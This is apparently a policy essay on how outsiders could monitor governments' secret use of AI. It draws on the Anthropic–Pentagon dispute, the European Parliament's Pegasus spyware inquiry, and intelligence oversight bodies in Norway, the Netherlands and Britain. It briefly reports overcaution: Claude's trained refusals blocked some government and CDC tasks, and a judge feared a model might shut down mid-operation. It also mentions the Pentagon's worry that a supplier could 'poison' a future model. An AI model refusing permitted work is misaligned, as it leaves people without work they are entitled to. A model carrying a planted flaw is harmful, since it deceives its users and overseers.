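| Remote updates | Anthropic cannot alter a running model or shut it down. A new model replaces the old one only after the government has tested and approved it. | How reliably the tests would find a hidden flaw |
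| Cleared staff | The company and some of its employees held Top Secret clearances. | What those employees learn when they help military users |

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own executives, and the company had a strong incentive in this case to appear powerless. But the Pentagon, which runs the systems, could have contradicted them and did not. Its lawyers stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

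The evidence covers only one company's models on Pentagon systems in early 2026, so other suppliers may see more or less. It also does not cover what intermediaries see. Anthropic supplied Claude through partners such as Palantir, and a partner that runs the software around a model could know far more about its use than the developer does.

Anthropic lacks access because of how the Pentagon set up the system, not because of a limit of the technology. On the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while on the government version the software only records scores for prompts. A monitor could request those scores without giving Anthropic access to military secrets, and use them to decide which prompts to examine first. However, a score designed to detect dangerous requests might miss a routine-looking search for a political opponent.

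A supplier can also learn indirectly how its model is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a supplier is more likely to learn of problems this way from users who want the model to do more, because an official who misuses a model that works perfectly has no reason to contact it.

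According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the secret US operation that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection to that use. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done anything to stop it, yet Michael cited the questioning as a reason to distrust the company.

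### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms OpenAI published at the time allow the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and an amendment a few days later barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances.

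The weapons clause largely repeats limits that already bind the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic wanted its ban to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI's technical arrangements may be more useful to a monitor. If its own safety software runs alongside the model, OpenAI could detect things that Anthropic could not. But it is unclear whether its employees with security clearances can read classified prompts, or whom they could tell about a breach.

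Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he then apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

OpenAI has said that it does not oversee the government. A company that takes this position can still enforce its own contract, but a monitor could not count on it to look for or report abuses that the contract allows.

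### Should a company be a check on the state?

The Pentagon's main argument is about who has the right to decide. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress and the courts set limits on both, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

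This argument also has a practical side, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

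Anthropic accepts part of this. Amodei wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that the two bans concerned broad areas of use. The distinction is reasonable, but it can fail in practice, because somebody has to interpret a general ban on autonomous weapons when a commander wants to use one in a particular battle.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the restrictions had interfered with the government's work. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the two bans had not affected a single government mission. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Both statements could be true, because contractual bans are separate from a model's trained refusals. The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and Anthropic had no technical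 means of enforcing the contract on military systems.

The case for letting companies act as a check is that a supplier's refusal could partly replace the refusals of soldiers and civil servants whose work AI takes over. A supplier can also refuse before anyone gets hurt, while a court usually acts later. And a developer may be the first to know that a model is too unreliable for a certain job, and officials have reason to want that technical judgement.

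However, one company's refusal has little effect if a competitor will take the contract, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. It would have more effect if every capable supplier refused, but that would give a handful of executives a great deal of power over an elected government. Their interests may also differ from the public's, because the government they would be assessing pays their companies.

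The Pentagon's argument is therefore fairly strong against a supplier's veto but much weaker against a supplier's testimony. A company that preserves records and answers a lawful monitor's questions does not stop any operation or decide which uses are lawful. Elected officials keep those powers and get better information about how their subordinates use them.

### The price of objecting

The Declaration's guarantee against reprisals covers the people election observers rely on for information, such as poll workers, party agents and voters. Anthropic complained publicly about contract terms but did not reveal a secret programme, so it was not an informant in this sense. But the government's response gives other suppliers an idea of what an actual informant might face.

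Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement, so the threat to Anthropic's other business was much more serious than the loss of the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

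Lin's preliminary order blocked the measures after nearly four weeks. By then federal agencies had begun removing Claude, and defence contractors were reconsidering their use of it. A court that cancels a reprisal cannot easily bring back customers who have already left, and a smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win.

Whether the Pentagon's response was a reprisal remains in dispute. Lin thought the record clearly showed that it was. The D.C. Circuit's majority saw a customer protecting itself from a supplier that would not accept its terms. Some of the Pentagon's reaction would have been legitimate on either view, since Anthropic itself accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. The question is whether a government that ends a contract may also warn others against doing business with the company.

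Other suppliers have to plan for the less favourable ruling. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work on AI told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. In his memo, Michael treated a question about one operation as a mark against Anthropic, so the safest course for a supplier is to ask nothing.

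### Who can speak about classified AI

Anthropic could argue its case in public because the contract terms were not secret. If a company discovered that officials were using its model to spy on opposition politicians, the evidence would probably be classified. Free speech law protects criticism of the government, but it gives a company no general right to publish classified records. US whistleblower laws mainly protect individuals and offer little to a company that loses its contracts for reporting what it found.

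Employees have somewhat better protection. Federal law bars defence contractors from punishing workers who report lawbreaking or abuse of authority on a defence contract to members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO or certain other recipients. If a report includes classified details, the recipient must also be authorised to see them. Separate laws cover work for the intelligence agencies. They let employees and contractors take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, by a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees.

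Officials can use similar channels, but these depend partly on the people they are meant to check. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, yet the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress for weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

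The need for security clearances also weakens the supplier as a witness. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as a reprisal, but courts are very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. An engineer who loses a clearance usually loses the job that required it, and an appeal within the government may take a long time.

None of these laws would protect someone who gave classified information to a journalist or to a foreign observation mission. That person could go to prison under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the defence that a disclosure served the public. Before a monitor of state AI could copy the Declaration's guarantee, legislators would have to name the monitor as a lawful recipient of classified information, so that an engineer or an officer could speak to it without committing a crime.

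Congress would need another rule to protect companies. It could forbid agencies to cite a supplier's report to the monitor as a reason for ending its contract or calling it a risk. Agencies can often find other reasons, so the law could also require them to prove that they would have acted without the report. Lin applied a similar test to Anthropic's free speech claim, and the government failed it.

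Compulsory reporting might work better. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law shields them from lawsuits by the customers they report. A similar law could require every military AI supplier to build in a log that goes straight to the monitor, and to report any serious breach its staff discover. An agency would have less reason to punish one company for doing what all its competitors must do, and it could not escape scrutiny by switching to a supplier that reports less.

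Such a duty would still produce little information if suppliers could see as little of the military's use as Anthropic could. The law can protect Anthropic's engineers when they speak about the Pentagon's prompts, but the engineers have never seen those prompts. Military users have, and perhaps so have the contractors who run the platform, so a monitor would need to reach these people first.

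## The European Parliament's spyware inquiry: investigating without access

When officials, suppliers and contractors stay silent, investigators can still start with the people a government has used its technology against. The European Parliament did this in 2022 and 2023, when it investigated Pegasus, a spying program that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus lets an operator take over a phone remotely, read years of old messages and switch on the microphone. In July 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of journalists and researchers, published its findings from a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. In March 2022 the Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware.

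### A committee that could only ask

The committee had to find out whether EU institutions or national authorities had broken EU law or administered it badly. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Detailed provisions governing the exercise of the European Parliament's right of inquiry* (1995) allow such a committee to ask a government for documents or for an official to question. The government must help unless secrecy or national security prevents it, and it only has to notify the Parliament to refuse. Any official it sends speaks on its instructions. Under the European Parliament's rules of procedure (2025), nobody has to testify under oath.

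The Parliament had already asked for stronger powers. To get them, it needs the consent of the Commission and the Council, where national governments sit, but the Council was unwilling to negotiate, according to the European Parliament's *Breaking the deadlock on strengthening Parliament's right of inquiry* (2021).

The committee sent questionnaires to all 27 governments and received few useful replies, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The governments then sent a joint answer, which the European Parliament's *Draft report of the Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2022) dismissed as having no substance. Poland's ministries declined to meet the committee's delegation, and Hungary's justice minister turned down repeated requests for talks. One committee member, Neumann, complained in *spyware report adopted in committee* that some officials would not answer even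 general questions about spyware. Several governments argued that spyware was a matter of national security, which the EU treaties leave to each country. The committee replied that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security.

Governments were more willing to answer the European Commission. It sent all of them similar questions in December 2022, and by March a large majority had replied, according to the European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023). The Commission can take a government to court for breaking EU law, which may explain the difference. But it set no deadline for assessing the replies.

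The committee could at least travel, and it visited Israel, Poland, Cyprus, Greece, Hungary and Spain. In Warsaw, the ministries refused to meet it, but it talked to staff of the Supreme Audit Office, which checks public spending. It would have found far fewer people to interview in a country with no independent institutions left.

### Where the evidence came from

The leaked list helped investigators decide which phones to examine, but it did not prove that anyone had attacked a particular phone. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list and found traces of a successful or attempted attack on 37. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had changed phones. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. The European Parliament's draft report described 50,000 people "who had been targeted", but the final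 version, *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023), changed this to "may have been targeted".

Forensic traces on phones were the strongest evidence. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has since found some on the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek substitute member of the committee, who contacted the group in May 2026. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a suspicious email address was looked up through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, at 10:16 on 21 October 2022. Two minutes later, a process that the researchers recognised as Pegasus used mobile data. They concluded with high confidence that the phone was infected then, and again in March 2023.

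The researchers were much less sure who had done it. The same email address had appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe, and they believe that each address belonged to a single operator. The infections occurred in Greece and Belgium, so the customer probably had a licence to spy in several EU countries. Scott-Railton and colleagues named no government and found no sign that Greece was responsible. Forensic evidence can therefore show that someone attacked a phone, roughly when, and with which product, but rarely which government did it or why.

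The authorities can also dispute the traces. Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked the phone of Ewa Wrzosek, a Polish prosecutor, up to six times in 2020. According to the European Parliament's final report, the prosecutor handling her complaint refused to let Citizen Lab examine the phone and picked another expert, who could not link any infection to Pegasus. Pegasus leaves few traces, so failing to find them does not prove that the phone was clean, but it gives the authorities a reason to drop the case.

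Forensic work also reaches only people who suspect something and hand over their phones. Sanchez Alonso (2022) reported that Citizen Lab had identified at least 65 targets in Spain, including four Catalan members of the European Parliament, and thought the Spanish authorities were probably responsible. According to press accounts, Spain's intelligence chief later told a closed parliamentary committee that her service had monitored 18 people with a judge's approval. Her account confirmed part of the finding but left at least 47 cases unexplained.

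Purchase records helped show who had the spyware. Poland's government at first denied buying Pegasus. In January 2022 the ruling party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, admitted the purchase but denied any political use. Later that month, a former head of the Supreme Audit Office showed a Senate committee two invoices that auditors had found in 2018. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had spent 25 million zloty from a fund meant for victims of crime. The invoices mentioned only "special technology means for detecting and preventing crime", so they were better evidence of the payment than of what was bought. Hungary confirmed its purchase in November 2021, but the politician who did so insisted that nobody had used the spyware against Hungarian citizens.

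Export records could have identified the other buyers, but Israel, which issues most of the licences, shared nothing about its customers. NSO told the committee that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries and ended its contracts with two, which it did not name. Most people assume these were Poland and Hungary. The head of Hungary's data protection authority, which had seen the secret contract, first told the committee that Hungary's supply had not ended, then said he did not know. NSO also testified that it investigates misuse only after whistleblowers or the media bring it information, so it would have had little to add about misuse even if it had been willing to talk.

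The committee could partly check victims' testimony against their phones, but claims about how the authorities worked were harder to verify. Wrzosek testified that the Polish services could choose a friendly judge by filing surveillance requests at night or at weekends, when they knew who was on duty. Her account is plausible, but she was in a dispute with the same authorities, and the committee could not inspect the requests.

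Court cases moved slowly. In Poland, victims could appeal if a prosecutor refused to investigate, so prosecutors often gave no formal answer. Five Poles began challenging their country's surveillance laws at the European Court of Human Rights in 2017 and won in 2024. They did not have to prove that anyone had spied on them, which would have been almost impossible. The ruling is probably the most useful legal precedent for people who suspect that a secret AI system has singled them out, although a ruling on the law does not reveal what officials did.

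### How much the committee got right

The committee adopted its final report on 8 May 2023. It had pieced together what it called a "partial but clear image", which showed illegitimate use of spyware in at least four countries: Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. It concluded that Poland's ruling party had used Pegasus as part of a system for watching its opponents and staying in power.

By the standards of election observation, the committee was not independent. Some of its members had been spyware targets themselves, or had relatives or staff who were. Party loyalty was another problem. Agence Europe reported that some sources expected the centre-right group to abstain on Greece and the social democrats on Spain, the countries where their respective allies were in government.

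A change of government in Poland in December 2023 provided a rare chance to check the committee's findings. The following April, the new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The committee's report had named about a dozen known or suspected Polish targets, roughly 2% of that total. Some of the 578 were probably ordinary criminal suspects, so the report may have covered a larger share of the political cases. The committee was right that Poland was using the spyware but had little idea how widely. Hungary's change of government in 2026 could make a similar check possible there.

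The Parliament endorsed the committee's proposals in June 2023 by 411 votes to 97. Its *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* called for EU legislation and a laboratory that could examine citizens' phones. That November, the Parliament passed its *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023). Panagiotopoulos (2026) wrote in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* that the Commission had still not proposed a spyware law by October 2026. By then the known targets included at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the Parliament.

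The committee could not pursue the matter itself, because inquiry committees may last no longer than 18 months and it had ended three years before Citizen Lab published its findings about Kouloglou. Whoever hacked his phone could have read the committee's confidential drafts and its plans for the trip to Greece and Cyprus. On the day of the first infection, a Greek journalist who had testified to the committee visited him in hospital. A monitor of state AI should expect similar attacks and should keep its informants' names off ordinary phones.

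### An AI system leaves nothing on the victim's phone

Spyware has to reach the victim's phone, so the victim ends up with some of the evidence. An AI system that searches data the government already holds never touches anything the victim owns. Suppose a security service uses AI to search tax files, travel records and purchased location data, and list the 500 people most likely to organise a protest. Those people might notice more trouble at airports, but they would have no infected device for Citizen Lab to examine. Apple warned Kouloglou on three dates that someone had targeted his phone, but no company could warn the people on this list.

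The committee pointed out that the start date a judge sets for surveillance offers little protection when spyware can copy years of old messages. An AI search of stored records raises the same problem because it can reach just as far back.

Outsiders would still have several sources of evidence about government AI:

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The supplier, the price and usually a stated purpose | Actual use, or systems that an agency built itself |
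| Budgets | How much an agency spends and how fast that grows | Which systems it bought, especially if it used secret or unrelated funds |
| Job notices | The skills and software an agency wants, sometimes before a system exists | Whether the project went ahead |
| Records requests | Internal rules, tests and approvals | Whatever the law exempts, which usually includes intelligence work |
| Leaks | Secret orders, uses and targets | Whether the documents are complete or typical |
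| Effects on people | Whether one group fares worse than similar people | Whether AI was the cause |

Contracts would reveal less about AI than they did about spyware. Pegasus has one purpose, so anyone who learns that a government bought it knows roughly what the government can do with it. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, and the invoice would look the same for all of them. Tracking computing power has a similar limit, because a satellite can spot a large data centre but not what runs inside it. Agencies can also hide the purchase. Poland bought Pegasus through an intermediary, and the Hungarian parliamentary committee that approved its country's purchase did not know what the product was.

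The value of records requests depends heavily on the country. In the United States, a lawsuit produced the immigration agencies' internal lists of AI tools, but according to the European Parliament's draft report, journalists' requests about spyware yielded little or nothing.

Effects on people come closest to replacing the forensic trace. Suppose tax officials audit 2% of taxpayers in a year, and a newspaper discovers that they audited 45 out of 1,000 opposition donors. Chance alone would produce about 20 audits, with a standard deviation of

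√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4.

45 is more than five standard deviations above that, so chance is not a serious explanation. But donors may be richer than most taxpayers, and officials may audit rich people more often. The newspaper should therefore compare them with donors to the governing party who have similar incomes. If officials had audited only 21 out of 1,000 of those donors, this would be strong evidence of political targeting, but it would not show that AI had picked the targets, since an official with a spreadsheet could have done the same. This method would also miss a system that watches people but has not yet acted against them.

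Outsiders could therefore often establish that a government had bought an AI system, and sometimes that a group of people was being treated unusually. In Poland, the infected phones linked the spyware purchase to the victims. With AI, evidence of that link would usually have to come from an insider or the agency's own logs.

The law could create some of the missing evidence by requiring agencies to tell people afterwards that an AI system had singled them out. The committee criticised Poland and Hungary for not notifying surveillance targets. People who received such notices could complain, and investigators could compare their cases much as Citizen Lab compares phones. Agencies would have good reasons to delay some notices, such as during an open investigation. But a judge or another independent body should have to approve each delay, because otherwise the notices might never arrive.

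### Whether to report without access

Election observers may stay away when their access is too poor, as ODIHR did in Tajikistan, to avoid guessing about an election they could not see or appearing to approve of it. If the Parliament's committee had followed the same rule, Poland could have ended the inquiry there by refusing to meet the committee.

This rule would probably not work for a monitor of state AI. Access to secret systems would be poor almost everywhere, at least at first, so the monitor would rarely report, and would publish nothing about the most secretive governments. Its silence would also do more harm than that of election observers. When foreign observers skip an election, parties and local groups can often still watch it, but few other outsiders would be watching a secret AI programme.

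The monitor could apply the observers' rule to visits but not to reports. The Parliament's committee was in little danger of appearing to approve of Poland's conduct, because it never claimed to have inspected anything and it named those who had turned it away. The danger is greater when a monitor accepts a guided demonstration of one harmless system, because the agency can then advertise it as an inspection. The monitor should decline such visits and continue to publish what it can learn from outside.

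A monitor that always reports gives up the threat to stay away, but few intelligence agencies would fear that threat anyway. Mistakes are a more serious concern. An agency may be unable to correct a false claim without revealing secrets, and a mistake like the draft's 50,000 victims could discredit everything else in a report. The Parliament's inquiry rules partly address this by requiring a committee to inform anyone its inquiry might harm, and to hear them if they ask. An AI monitor could similarly send the agency its draft and publish the reply. It should also state how confident it is in each finding, as Citizen Lab did with Kouloglou's phone. If it had no access, it should avoid writing that it "found no abuse", because many readers would take this to mean there was none.

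A government's refusal to cooperate with a monitor is usually weak evidence of abuse when honest governments also have secrets to protect. The monitor could give a refusal more weight once there is specific evidence for the government to answer. By early 2022, Poland's government faced such evidence in the form of invoices and phones infected with spyware. It could have explained this evidence in private to a judge or to a parliamentary committee with opposition members, but its majority in the lower house rejected calls for an investigation.

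## Intelligence oversight bodies: permanent access to secret systems

Some democracies give outside overseers a standing legal right to inspect their intelligence services. A service cannot simply turn them away, the way Poland's ministries turned away the European Parliament's committee. Norway's EOS Committee oversees the country's foreign intelligence service, its police security service and several smaller bodies. In the Netherlands, the CTIVD oversees the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military counterpart, the MIVD. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, heads an office called IPCO that oversees about 600 public authorities, including the spy agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

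The table draws mostly on the EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) and IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| | EOS Committee | CTIVD | IPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Parliament elects seven members for up to four years | The lower house nominates three people for each seat and ministers choose one | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice secretary |
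| What it can open | The services' own systems, except "particularly sensitive" files | All relevant systems; it can also question staff under oath | Records of covert operations; it can compel authorities to hand over documents |
| How often it looks | 18 inspections in 2025 | Some subjects all year round, others in long investigations | 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence |
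| What it publishes | An annual report and occasional special reports | An annual report and most of its investigations | An annual report |
| What stays secret | Whatever the service concerned has classified | State secrets, which go to ministers and a parliamentary committee | Whatever the prime minister withholds after consulting IPCO |

The Norwegian services do not learn what the committee has searched for in their systems, so officials cannot tidy up the particular files that interest an inspector. Election observers lack this advantage because everyone in the polling station can see them.

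The three bodies differ in their power to stop what they find. The EOS Committee can criticise a service but cannot give it orders. British judges working with the Commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. Since July 2024 the CTIVD has been able to make the Dutch services destroy certain large datasets that they want to keep beyond the normal legal limit.

### What inspectors have found

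Norway's foreign intelligence service may copy internet traffic that crosses the border. It may store metadata, such as who emailed whom and when, in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store the content of messages only for specific targets and with a court's permission. In November 2025 the EOS Committee told parliament that the service had been storing the subject lines of emails in bulk along with the metadata. The service agreed that subject lines are content and that storing them was unlawful. It had bought software that was not tailored to its needs and had done too little to ensure that the system complied with the law. An agency that buys an AI system could easily make the same mistake, and nobody without access to the system would notice.

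A monitor of state AI would often have to determine whether a service had targeted people for their politics. The CTIVD investigated this question when a parliamentary inquiry asked it whether the Dutch services had investigated critics of the government's coronavirus policy. It searched the services' systems and reported in February 2026 that criticism alone had never been the reason for an investigation. In every case it examined, the service had grounds to suspect a danger, such as incitement to violence.

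The Dutch power to order destruction has worked without anyone formally using it. The CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), a report on large datasets that mostly concern people of no interest to the services, describes a case in which the CTIVD told a service that it saw reason to use the power, and the service withdrew its request to keep the data. However, the power covers only datasets that the services obtained by special means such as hacking, not those they bought or received from other agencies. The services themselves more often classify these excluded datasets as sensitive. Bought data is also an obvious input for an AI system.

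### What inspectors could not see

The EOS Committee is not allowed to open the Norwegian foreign intelligence service's "particularly sensitive" files, which include the identities of human sources and details of some operations abroad. Parliament created the exception in 1999 and kept it in 2017. The committee receives regular updates on how much information falls into the category, and can read a file once the service no longer considers it particularly sensitive. A service that wanted to hide something would be tempted to move it into the protected category, but the updates would at least let the committee notice a sudden increase and ask about it.

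In Britain, a minister tried to make an ad hoc exception to the Commissioner's access. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO's inspectors noticed that officials had cited certain documents when applying for permission to carry out operations abroad. The Foreign Office would not show them the documents, and in July 2024 the foreign secretary upheld the refusal, saying the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. No authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. The Commissioner formally demanded the documents under his legal powers, and a new foreign secretary handed them over that September. It is hard to say how the dispute would have ended without the change of government.

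An oversight body with permanent access to a system may still find that its records lack the information it needs. The Dutch services' logs show who looked up what in a dataset, but the CTIVD found that they often cannot show whether that person was allowed to, because permissions change, staff move between departments, and the logs do not reliably preserve the rules that applied at the time. Several employees did have unauthorized access, although the services discovered and reported most of these cases themselves. Making the logs tamper-evident would not have supplied the missing information. Each entry also needs to record the permission in force at the time.

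*Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026), an article by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that the services had failed in this area before. The CTIVD made 13 recommendations this time. In reply, the AIVD and MIVD (2026) promised to extend their logging and said they were building software to end an employee's access automatically when their permission expired.

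Overseers also depend on honest answers. MI5 gave British courts false evidence about an informant known as Agent X, and a BBC journalist's recording of a phone call, rather than an inspection, exposed it. Insiders can help by reporting such problems. British law lets current and former employees take serious concerns to IPCO, including secret ones, which solves one of the problems that suppliers' engineers face in the United States. But IPCO received only three new disclosures in 2024 from all the authorities it oversees. It found one unsubstantiated, closed another for lack of information and was still investigating the third.

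### What overseers have done about AI

By 2026 the three bodies had mostly been working out where the services use AI and which uses to worry about. The EOS Committee paid particular attention to AI in its 2025 inspections of the foreign intelligence service. It also held a public conference on AI with the heads of the services. In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory investigation into how the Dutch services use AI and what risks this creates for citizens. It would wait for the results before deciding whether to examine the legality of particular uses.

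IPCO has defined which uses of AI fall within its remit and given its inspectors a framework for recognising them. It published two documents on AI in spring 2025 (IPCO, 2025). It can also call on a panel of six technical experts. According to Computer Weekly, the panel's chair is a computer scientist who has worked on AI.

The public still knows very little about how intelligence agencies use AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, investigated this with Britain as its main example, but had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks. It concluded that agencies can probably use AI to analyse people's opinions, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets, but it could not establish which agency does which of these things, or to whom.

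Privacy International also argues that British agencies use AI with "few guardrails", partly because the government exempts them from many rules. That may be too strong, since an agency that needs a warrant to intercept a message still needs one if software will read it. But a warrant regulates how an agency gets data more than what a new model can work out from it. The CTIVD found a similar gap in the Netherlands, where some departments used large datasets for supporting work without the usual limits on access and storage because they did not count this as intelligence work. The CTIVD's examples of supporting work include improving models, so an agency could be training AI on millions of people's data under weaker rules than those for looking up one suspect.

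The oversight bodies are also small. The chair of the EOS Committee works about 30% of full time and the other members about 20%, and a permanent secretariat supports them. They could not read a year of search logs, so they need software to select which entries they read.

Suppose a service makes a million searches a year, of which 200 are abusive. Software checks every entry and flags 90% of the abusive searches, along with 1% of the legitimate ones by mistake. It would flag

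200 × 0.9 + 999,800 × 0.01 ≈ 10,200 searches.

Only about 180 of these 10,200 searches, or fewer than 2%, would be abusive, but an inspector who read the same number at random would expect to find two. At 15 minutes each, checking all 10,200 would take about 2,550 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

Such checks are possible only if the systems support them. The EOS Committee has asked Norway's foreign intelligence service to build oversight functions into its system for collecting internet traffic, and was still following their development in 2025. MI5 recently tightened its own audits of the reasons staff give for searching bulk personal data. Its reported errors in this area rose from 43 in 2023 to 113 in 2024, mostly because the audits caught typing mistakes. As with NASA's longer AI inventory, a higher count can reflect better reporting.

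### One report in secret, another in public

Overseers who read secret files usually report in two tiers. The full findings go to cleared readers, such as ministers or a parliamentary committee, and the public gets a version without the secrets. In Norway, the EOS Committee first sends each service the passages about it. The service can correct factual mistakes and point out classified information, and its decision on what is classified binds the committee. In the Netherlands, the secret version goes to ministers and to the CIVD, the lower-house committee that scrutinises the secret side of intelligence policy. The CTIVD's report on large datasets had no secret version, but its 2025 report on the AIVD's treatment of a man named Nissi was entirely secret.

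The case for the secret tier is strong. A published detail can identify an informant, who may then be killed. Targets who learn how a service watches them can change their phones or habits, and a foreign partner may stop sharing intelligence if it expects to read about it in a parliamentary report. An adversary who knows what an AI system looks for can also feed it misleading data. Secrecy gives overseers more access too, since services would resist opening their files to anyone who might publish them.

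The drawback is that the public cannot check an oversight body's findings against the evidence, as sceptics of an election result can by going back to the tally sheets. The CTIVD's finding on coronavirus critics is reassuring only to people who already trust the CTIVD. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)* (2026) records that a member of parliament could question the minister about the wording of the report, but this did not give access to the files.

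People directly affected by a case may learn no more about it than anyone else. Frode Berg, a Norwegian whom Russia imprisoned for spying, had carried out errands for Norway's foreign intelligence service. The EOS Committee investigated the case, but neither Berg nor his lawyer was allowed to see its report, according to NewsinEnglish.no. Norway classifies even the fact that someone is not under surveillance, so a person who complains of surveillance can learn only whether the committee found valid grounds for criticism.

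A public summary can also be so vague that it hides the main point. When the broadcaster NRK revealed that Norway's foreign intelligence service had collected data on Norwegians' international communications for years, the lawyer Jon Wessel-Aas complained that the public had previously had only "cryptic hints" from a 2016 EOS report, according to NewsinEnglish.no. The public debate began with documents that Edward Snowden leaked, even though the committee had access.

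Overseers can publish more than that without exposing sources. IPCO disclosed the foreign secretary's refusal, and MI5's and GCHQ's failure to locate a considerable number of laptops, memory sticks and other devices that might have held material up to top secret. It also explained a legal dispute in which it found that both agencies had broken official guidance by asking companies to hand over communications data voluntarily. The government then removed the relevant paragraph from the guidance. The Commissioner had accepted that the paragraph was hard to apply, so the removal was not simply a way of escaping criticism, but readers could see the change and object to it.

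Slow reporting is a weakness of the British arrangement. The Commissioner sent the report on 2024 to the prime minister in July 2025, and it was published that December. By then, anything it described from January 2024 was almost two years old.

Someone with security clearance who argues against the agency could partly make up for the absence of the public. When Norway's police security service asks a court for permission to bug or secretly film someone, the court appoints a lawyer to defend the target's interests without telling the target. This lawyer is the closest equivalent to a party agent in a polling station. But when the EOS Committee reviewed court decisions from recent years, it found that these lawyers had raised no objection in 84% of cases and that none of their appeals had succeeded. Perhaps nearly all the requests were justified, or perhaps a lawyer who cannot speak to the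 client has little to argue with.

### Clearances, budgets and appointments

If the public has to trust the overseer, it matters who can influence the overseer. Security clearances are the most direct means of control. Members and staff of the EOS Committee need the highest level, which a state authority has to grant. In the Netherlands, a unit of the AIVD vets people for sensitive posts, so the CTIVD's staff need the approval of a service they inspect. Even if the AIVD never abuses this power, an inspector may hesitate to antagonize the people who will carry out the next background check. Delaying a clearance could be as effective as refusing it, and the EOS Committee describes long waits across the Norwegian system that put careers on hold.

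A monitor of state AI could reduce this risk by having a court or a parliamentary office make the final decision on its staff's clearances. A clearance could also last for an inspector's whole term unless a service proved to a judge that keeping it posed a specific danger.

A government can also put slower pressure on a monitor through its budget. The Home Office funds IPCO, which inspects the Home Office and has called its failure to plan for replacing old interception software "unacceptable". IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although requests for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. The Commissioner warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions on police requests. Parliament could tie a monitor's budget to what agencies spend on AI, so that the budget grows with the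 monitor's work.

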